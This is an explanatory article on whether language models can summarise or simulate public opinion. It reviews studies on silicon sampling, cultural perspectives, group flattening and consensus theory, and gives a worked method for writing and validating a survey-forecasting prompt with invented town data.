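| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 |

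The correlation is tetrachoric, which is meant for data with two possible values. If the candidates are evenly matched, a correlation of 0.90 means that the model's prediction matches the person's vote for about 86% of people. The 2020 result is impressive because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But 2020 had the largest error in the overall share as well as the highest correlation. A model can therefore be good at telling who is more likely to vote Republican and still get the total wrong by six points.

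The backstories also made each person's vote easier to predict, because they included party and ideology, and strong Republicans rarely vote for a Democrat. The match was poor for people who leaned toward neither party, since GPT-3 had to rely on the other facts about them.

The third test was harder to pass by relying on stereotypes. Each prompt was an interview containing a person's real answers to eleven questions, much like a few-shot prompt, and GPT-3 predicted the answer to a twelfth. Argyle and colleagues then measured the association between each pair of questions on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. The real and simulated associations differed by only 0.026 on average, and GPT-3 reproduced weak associations as well as strong ones. This is the paper's best evidence that a model contains many groups' views and some of the structure connecting them.

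### A library or a superposition

*GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, a forum post, compares GPT-3 to a library to explain why it makes little sense to ask what the model believes. A library contains many people's views without summarizing them, and it can hold two books that contradict each other because it only stores them. GPT-3, by contrast, chooses between contradictory sources based on the prompt's style, so it may give one shape for the Earth after a school science text and another after a flat-earth rant. If the style doesn't settle the matter, it picks at random.

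Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, try to resolve a contradiction or else describe the controversy, which is closer to what a summary should do. The comparison with a library also makes the model look better than it is in one respect, because a model's answer doesn't come with a title and author as a book does.

Small differences in wording can change which sources a model's answer resembles. In the discussion under *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory*, a post on a statistics blog, one reader described asking ChatGPT what the *Éléments de mathématique* had to offer mathematics education and getting warm praise. When the reader asked the same about Bourbaki, the pen name of the book's authors, the answer was more neutral and included reservations. The reader guessed that admirers tend to use the title and critics the pen name. This is only one anecdote, but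 it fits the idea that a prompt selects a kind of writer.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more systematically in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They borrowed "superposition" from physics, where a particle can be in several states until someone measures it. In their view, a model likewise holds many perspectives, and every prompt brings out one of them. Perspectives can belong to computer code and automatic log files as well as to people.

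They gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT two questionnaires, one on ten personal values and one on six dimensions of culture. Before each question, they changed something that should have been irrelevant:

- The model had a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke.
- The question appeared as a chat message, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX.
- The prompt began with a Wikipedia paragraph about a genre of music, such as jazz or gospel.

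Each set-up ran with 50 different orders of the answer options. Conversation topic and text format significantly affected all sixteen scores, and the music paragraphs affected thirteen. For example, the model scored higher on indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar, and lower on benevolence when the question was written as C++ code instead of chat.

Many of these shifts were large as well as statistically significant. Kovač and colleagues found that they often exceeded the changes people show over eight years of early adulthood. Didenko and colleagues found stable rankings of models, which suggests that newer models may be steadier.

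These shifts are a problem for the summary view, because a summary of people's values shouldn't depend on whether the question follows a paragraph about gospel music, but they don't show that the model lacks information about people. Kovač and colleagues also told sixteen models which values to express, then measured how much higher the requested values scored on average than the others, with all scores scaled from 0 to 1. The largest difference was 0.68 for personal values but only about 0.28 for cultural ones, so even a direct request brought out some perspectives much better than others.

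A language model could summarize people's views the way a poll does only if its training text represented people fairly, its repeated answers worked like answers from separate respondents, and its later training did not change the balance of views. Anyone who treats the result as fact must also assume that what most people agree on is true.

### Who wrote the text

People who write a lot online count for more in training text. Suppose that in a town of 1,000, ten residents each write 50 posts against letting dogs run free, and 40 residents each write one post in favour. About 93% of the posts are against, although 80% of the writers are in favour. The other 950 residents wrote nothing, so their views don't appear. As commenters on the blog post point out, internet text is also unbalanced by age, income, country and personality, and developers filter it before training.

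Argyle and colleagues proposed a correction called silicon sampling. It takes the mix of backgrounds from a representative survey instead of from the model:

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

Here *V* is an answer, such as a vote, and *B* is a background. Suppose a model outputs "yes" 60% of the time when answering as a young person and 30% of the time when answering as an old person. If young people wrote 80% of the text, the uncorrected answer is 54% yes. If young people make up 40% of the population, the corrected answer is 42% yes.

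The correction fixes the proportions of the groups but not the answers within them. If old people who post online are more in favour than old people who don't, the 30% is too high, and reweighting by age won't lower it. Argyle and colleagues say the method works as long as the model gets the answers for each background right. Checking that requires answers from real people.

### A thousand answers from one model

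Running a language model many times on the same question measures the model's own probability of giving each answer, which may differ from the share of the public that would give it. Suppose 55% of the public would say yes. A random sample of 1,000 people will typically miss that figure by about 1.6 percentage points, and a larger sample will typically come closer. If the model says yes with a probability of 70%, 1,000 runs will produce about 70% yes answers, and a million runs will typically come closer to 70%.

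Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that going from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. (Verasight, which produced the report, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.) Simulated samples can also agree closely with each other and still be wrong. In *Consistently Wrong*, according to CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey about meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with people and with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's.

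*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares repetition with other ways of getting a distribution, using 36 questions about family life from a survey of 32 countries. The table gives each method's total variation distance from the countries' combined answers.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Same question 500 times | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Simulated individuals | – | 0.37 |
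| Estimated average and standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Stated percentages | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Repetition was the worst method for both models, even though the prompt called for one randomly selected participant's answer each time. GPT-4.1 was four times closer when it gave percentages. The survey data came out after both models' training ended, but their training data may have included results from the survey's four earlier rounds on family life.

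A model's answers also depend on training that isn't designed to represent the public. Human feedback shifted OpenAI's older models toward the views of liberal and well-educated people. One reader of the blog post argued that this is part of the product, because a chatbot is useful only if it talks like a particular person rather than an average of all its training text. The developer had to choose some point of view, though it could have chosen a different one. A base model avoids this problem, but its answers still depend on who wrote its training text.

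### One shared view or several

Even a perfect sample of people may not share a single view to summarise. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in 1986, provides a way to test whether they do. It treats a group's shared view as an unknown answer key, and the test is whether one key can explain who agrees with whom.

In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, each person knows the shared answer with probability *D*, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. Two people give the same answer if both know it, and half the time if at least one is guessing. If *M* is the share of questions on which persons *i* and *j* match, then

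$$M_{ij} = D_i D_j + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D_i D_j), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_i D_j = 2M_{ij} - 1$$

Suppose three residents answer 100 questions about how people should behave in the park.

| Pair | Same answers | Agreement corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 86 | 0.72 |
| Anna and Carla | 77 | 0.54 |
| Ben and Carla | 74 | 0.48 |

Anna's competence squared is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.6 for Carla. A single answer key is consistent with all three pairs, and the analysis can rebuild it by giving Anna's answers the most weight. But a perfect fit is easy to get with only three people, so a real test needs more people.

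Suppose two dog owners match on 90 of 100 questions, two birdwatchers also match on 90, and each dog owner matches each birdwatcher on only 50. The corrected agreement is 0.8 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. If all four shared a single key, an agreement of 0 would mean that at least one of the two people being compared was only guessing. But someone who was only guessing wouldn't match a neighbour on 90 questions. The residents must therefore have two keys, and an average of their answers wouldn't describe either pair.

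For larger groups, researchers look for a single dominant factor in the whole table of agreement. A common rule of thumb is that the largest factor should be at least three times as large as the next, and nobody's competence should be negative. In the example with two keys, the two largest factors are equal.

Running this test on repeated answers from one model would be a mistake. If the model nearly always gives the same answer, the test would find one shared view and very competent respondents even if the public were evenly divided. Simulated owners and birdwatchers might produce two answer keys, but those would reflect how the model portrays the two groups.

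Competence in this theory also means knowing what the group thinks, which may be false. If most residents believe that bread is good for ducks, a vet who disagrees will get a low score. Bread's effect on ducks doesn't depend on what residents believe, but for some questions the consensus determines the correct answer. According to the forum post, if GPT-3 can play chess, it is because people online agree on the rules, and agreement is all that makes a rule of chess correct.

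### Flattened and exaggerated groups

Simulated respondents often differ too little within a group. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as participants in the election survey that Argyle and colleagues used, and rate how warmly they felt toward eleven social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated ratings varied less. The estimated effects of characteristics such as age or party also often differed significantly from those in the human data. Small changes in wording altered the results, and so did repeating the same prompt three months later.

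This conflicts with Argyle and colleagues' results less than it seems. They used GPT-3, while ChatGPT had gone through instruction tuning, which tends to narrow answers. The instability is harder to dismiss, because other researchers have since found that listing the same facts about each respondent in a different order can move overall estimates by ten points or more.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) give two reasons to expect models to misrepresent identity groups. Online text rarely states who wrote it, so a prompt that names an identity may bring out what outsiders write about the group instead of what its members write. Training also rewards likely answers, which hides differences among a group's members. They found both problems in four models, in studies with 3,200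 participants and 16 identities. The first reason seems stronger, because much of this loss of differences probably comes from instruction tuning.

Differences between groups can grow while differences within them shrink. Suppose 60% of one group and 45% of another would say yes. A model that turns each group's majority into near-unanimity might report 95% and 5%, widening the gap from 15 points to 90. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated Americans exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal. In the same project, Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

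Dillion and colleagues tested a newer prompting method by giving Llama the demographic details of 16,000 real participants and comparing its answers with theirs. The correlation was 0.28, so the simulated answers accounted for only about 8% of the variation in people's answers. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because people of the same age, sex and country often disagree.

Stated percentages are better for groups, but how well they work depends on the model. When Dillion and colleagues asked for ratings of moral scenarios, Qwen3-32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of 144. Asking for an average and a standard deviation was more reliable, but their method turns these into a curve with a single peak. If a town's residents mostly choose 1 or 5 on a five-point scale, the curve peaks at 3, which few people chose. A longer prompt that let the model describe two peaks gave a worse match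 overall.

The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's moral ratings were further from people's when its confidence was higher. GPT-5's confidence had no clear relation to the error in its ratings, though it helped predict how well its percentages would match people's.

### Forecasts and measurements

Defenders reply that many of these failures come from asking a model to play a person, when it would do better at estimating people's views. Dillion and colleagues make this argument, and their results support it. GPT-5's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings of 727 Americans, and at 0.95 on scenarios written for the study, which the model was unlikely to have seen. But the model's ratings were typically off by about one point on a scale from −4 to 4, several times the difference between two random halves of the human sample.

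Argyle and colleagues never claimed that a model could simulate a particular individual. They suggested testing the model on a topic first, then using simulated samples to try out questions and find promising relationships before paying for a human survey. Their lists of words about the two parties cost $29 to produce. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) makes a similar argument about consumer research, where researchers should use human evidence about the exact target to decide whether to trust, correct or abandon the simulated answers. It cites a study of laptops in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what buyers would pay for more storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures.

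*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports in its title that simulations also improve when the model has more information about each person. This gives the summary view little support, because the extra accuracy comes from what people said about themselves, not from what the model already contained.

Synthetic polls did respectably in the newest election results for a method that interviews nobody. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the two parties across 14 US Senate races in 2026, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Synthetic polls are most accurate on familiar questions. Morris and colleagues found that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much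 as 12.8 on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters constantly ask about presidential approval, so a system could do well on it by knowing roughly what earlier polls had found.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. An election forecast can use any information that works, even if nobody talks to voters, whereas a measurement has to be tied to the thing it measures. By this distinction, a model can usefully forecast opinion without summarizing it, much as a well-read journalist can guess a poll result without asking anyone.

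The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but considers asking real people a core part of polling. For some purposes this objection would apply even to a perfect model, because if a council correctly forecast how its residents would vote on the dogs, the residents still wouldn't have voted.

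## How should such a prompt be written and checked?

A council that wants to forecast its residents' answers should first test its prompt on questions whose real answers it already has. The whole procedure has eight steps:

1. State the target group and the kind of consensus wanted.
2. Get the group's real answers to earlier questions.
3. Choose a few of those questions, close to the new one, as examples.
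4. Hold the other questions back for testing.
5. Fix the format of the examples and the answer.
6. Run the prompt with the options and examples in different orders.
7. Decide how to read the model's answer.
8. Compare the results with simple baselines.

### The group, the answers and the examples

"Residents" could mean everyone who lives in the town, registered voters, or people who use the park. The prompt should name the group that answered the survey.

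The kind of consensus determines how to score the prompt. If the council wants the most common answer, it can count how often the prompted model picks the right option. If it wants the distribution of answers, it needs to measure the total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions. If it wants a statement that everyone would accept, it needs to include the residents' own opinions in the prompt and have the residents rate the result. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers who simulate surveys identify which properties of the data a particular use depends on, then test each one separately.

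The example answers must come from real people, because answers written by a model would only feed its own assumptions back into the prompt. They should also come from enough people to reflect how the group splits. If a group splits 40/30/20/10, a random sample of 100 members will differ from that split by about 0.07 on average, and a sample of 1,000 by about 0.02.

Good examples cover a similar subject to the new question without rewording it. The selection method of Meister and colleagues aims for this balance, while *Speak vs. Know* kept the five most similar questions for two of its datasets. For countries, which had each answered few questions, it used any five other questions from the same country. A user can't know how much an example's answers differ from the answers to the new question, but can choose examples whose answers differ from one another. Some should be about proposals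 that the group opposes, so that "support" isn't the most common answer in every example.

Five examples is more a convention than a finding. In June 2026, Anthropic recommended three to five for prompts in general.

If the group has answered only a few dozen questions, each can serve in turn as the test question, with examples chosen afresh from the rest. The examples must not include rewordings of the test question. Published survey results may also have been in the model's training data, so recent or unpublished answers make a better test. Registering predictions in advance, as Bafna and colleagues did, rules out that possibility.

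### A complete prompt

This prompt is for an invented town, and its percentages are invented too.

```
TASK
The results below come from a 2026 survey of adults living in Millbrook.
Estimate how the same adults would answer one new question.
The new question may divide them differently from the earlier ones.
Reply with one line in the same format as the results. Use whole
percentages that add up to 100, and write nothing else.
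```

ANSWER OPTIONS
A = strongly support    B = somewhat support
C = somewhat oppose     D = strongly oppose

SURVEY RESULTS
Proposal: Fine owners who do not clean up after their dogs.
A 71, B 20, C 6, D 3

Proposal: Require dogs to be on a lead in the park at all times.
A 14, B 22, C 31, D 33

Proposal: Close part of the park in spring to protect nesting birds.
A 22, B 41, C 24, D 13

Proposal: Spend more on lighting in the park.
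A 30, B 44, C 18, D 8

Proposal: Let cars park next to the playground.
A 6, B 15, C 29, D 50

NEW QUESTION
Proposal: Let dogs run free in the park before nine in the morning.
```

The instructions say that "the same adults" will answer the new question. The template in *Speak vs. Know* also includes a reminder, just before the new question, that the group hasn't changed.

The AI companies' official advice on examples is mostly about tasks such as sorting reviews or extracting data, so it covers format better than opinion. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends examples that resemble the real task, vary enough to avoid unintended patterns, and sit inside tags that separate them from the instructions. Here, the headings in capitals separate them. Google's *Prompt design strategies* adds that examples should share the same layout, including spaces and line breaks.

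The companies disagree about whether examples and instructions are both necessary. Google's guide recommends always including examples and says that clear ones can replace the instructions. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says that instructions should always accompany examples, because the model may otherwise pick up the wrong pattern. Both warn that too many examples can make a model stick too closely to them. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which covers the company's older o-series models, suggests trying a prompt without examples first.

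For opinions, Google Cloud's advice is safer than OpenAI's, because five rows of percentages don't show who answered. OpenAI's suggestion adds almost no work, because the council needs a version without examples for comparison anyway.

### Changing the order and reading the answer

The council should run the prompt once with A as "strongly support" and once with A as "strongly oppose", moving the percentages in the examples to match. Reversing the scale is better than shuffling it, because a shuffled scale is confusing to read. The council should also run the prompt with the examples in several orders. The forecast is the average of all these runs, with answers matched by meaning rather than by letter.

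It is usually best to have the model write its answer as percentages, and with some models this is the only practical method. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna.

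A model may also reply with text that a program can't read as percentages. *Speak vs. Know* asked again at higher temperatures until it got a valid answer. Many current models support structured outputs, which force the reply into a set format. Anthropic recommends these over the older method of writing the start of the model's reply, which its models since Claude 4.6 reject with an error.

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* strongly recommends fixing the exact model version, because even versions within the same family can answer differently. A test result for one version may not hold for the next.

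### One question, with invented numbers

Suppose the council later asks the residents about dogs before nine, and 40% strongly support the idea, 30% somewhat support it, 20% somewhat oppose it and 10% strongly oppose it. The table gives each forecast's total variation distance from those answers. All the numbers are invented.

| Forecast | A | B | C | D | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the group | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0.40 |
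| Group named | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Group named, five examples | 45 | 30 | 17 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Uniform guess | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.20 |
| Average of the five examples | 29 | 28 | 22 | 21 | 0.13 |
| Lead question, reversed | 33 | 31 | 22 | 14 | 0.07 |

Naming the group halved the distance from 0.40 to 0.20, the same score as a uniform guess. Unlike a uniform guess, though, the model's answer correctly favoured the group's most common choice. If the council only wanted to know that choice, naming the group was enough on this question.

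Adding examples cut the distance to 0.05. But simply reversing the answers to the lead question gives 0.07 without a model (last row), since opposing a lead rule is roughly the same as supporting free-running dogs. Most of the success on this question could therefore come from a single example.

The right baselines depend on the use. For simulated individuals, *When Synthetic Users Fail* used a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. None of its four models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, beat the strongest baseline. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. The models were given only demographic descriptions, and might have done better if they had also seen each person's past answers. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* compares models with four standard statistical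 methods, including random forests.

### Why one question proves little

A distance of 0.05 on one question could easily be luck. If the council had surveyed only 100 people, its result would typically miss the true split by 0.07, more than the prompt's apparent error. The question may also be unusually easy, as the lead question suggests.

The council should therefore calculate the gain over a baseline on every test question. Suppose that on ten questions, the uniform guess's distance minus the prompt's distance is 0.15, 0.11, 0.09, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02, −0.01, −0.03 and −0.06. The first is the question about dogs before nine. The average gain is 0.045, less than a third of the gain on that question. A 95% range for the average is

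$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average gain, *s* is the standard deviation of the gains, *n* is the number of questions, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on *n*. Here *s* is 0.066 and *t* is 2.26, so the range is 0.045 ± 0.047, or from −0.002 to 0.092. The prompt may be no better than a uniform guess. With 40 questions and the same average and spread, the range would be about 0.024 to 0.066, which is fairly good evidence of a gain.

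Meister and colleagues used a bootstrap instead. It draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and takes the average. This is done 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the range. For the ten gains above, a bootstrap gives roughly 0.01 to 0.08, which excludes zero. The formula is more trustworthy here because bootstrap ranges tend to be too narrow with so few questions.

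Both methods assume that the questions are separate pieces of evidence. The council learns less from ten questions about dogs than from ten about different parts of town life, and one question asked of six groups shouldn't count as six.

Trying many prompts and keeping the one with the highest score also tends to inflate that score. If ten equally good prompts have average scores that vary independently with a standard error of 0.02, the best of them will look about 0.03 better than it is. The council should choose a prompt using one set of questions and report its score on a set it has not yet used.

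How small the distance must be depends on the purpose, and Meister and colleagues deliberately set no threshold. If the council only wants to know whether most residents support the idea, the forecast of 75% support is close enough to the true 70%. The same forecast would be a serious error if the idea needed 75% support to pass.

### Signs of copying, stereotypes and instability

Copying is likely when the forecast nearly repeats one of the examples, or when replacing one example changes the forecast a lot. A direct check is to falsify the percentages in one example and see whether the forecast shifts to match them. Some shift is reasonable, because the example is meant as evidence. But if changing the lead question's percentages to 60/25/10/5 reverses the forecast while the other four examples stay the same, the forecast depends almost entirely on that question.

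Another check is whether the group's answers help more than the format alone. The persona prompt in *Speak vs. Know*, which uses examples from a random group, can serve as a control. If it does as well as the prompt with the residents' answers, those answers aren't helping.

The clearest sign of a stereotype is a gap between groups that is much larger in the forecasts than in the survey. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to roughly 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Anyone using the simulated answers to choose which group to target would have chosen the wrong one in half of the American cases. Larger models did no better. The council could run the same check on dog owners and other residents if its survey recorded who owned a dog.

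A prompt is unstable if a change that shouldn't matter moves the forecast. If one order of the options gives 45/30/17/8 and the reverse gives 30/30/22/18, the two forecasts are 0.15 apart, which is as large as the prompt's whole gain over the uniform guess on this question. Averaging the two may still give a good forecast, but the score from either order alone is weak evidence of how good the prompt is.

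According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, passing all these checks isn't enough. Its tests apply to only one family of questions, one group, one model version, one prompt and one period, and it requires human evidence on the target question before anyone trusts the result. Full survey results on that question would make the model unnecessary, so a small pilot survey is a reasonable compromise.

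### When to use another method

A regression is worth trying when the model usually ranks the options correctly but is too confident. In the invented case, averaging the named-group forecast with a uniform guess flattens it to 42.5/25/17.5/15 and cuts the distance from 0.20 to 0.075, without any examples in the prompt. A regression needs enough answered questions to fit the line and some left over for testing.

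The council should check a correction for each group it cares about. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* cites a case in which a correction fitted to the whole population reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7% and increased it for women by 58.5%.

A new survey is better when the question is new or local, when differences between groups matter, or when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. The survey can be small. A truly random sample of 100 people would miss a 40/30/20/10 split by about 0.07, while the lowest average error in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues was 0.146, for Claude Opus with five examples on US opinion. Newer models may do better, but a survey of 300 people would also be more accurate than one of 100.

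Many people don't respond to real surveys. A model's predictions can help correct for this when the council knows whom it invited and when known characteristics, such as age, explain who replied. They can't when people's opinions on the question affect whether they reply, for example if strong opponents of loose dogs ignore the council's letters. In simulations of that situation, *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* found that the corrected estimates stayed badly biased, and that ranges meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so at most 0.2% of the time.

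Simulated answers can still help the council decide what to ask. Bafna and colleagues suggest ranking candidate questions by their predicted average to find those that nearly everyone would answer the same way. Their simulations also gave some indication of which questions Black and white residents would answer differently (a rank correlation of 0.68), and which questions employed and unemployed residents would answer differently (0.57).

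For questions of fact, the council should ask an expert. Even a perfect forecast of what ecologists would say about loose dogs and nesting birds would give only their general opinion, whereas an ecologist who visits the park can find out where the birds nest.
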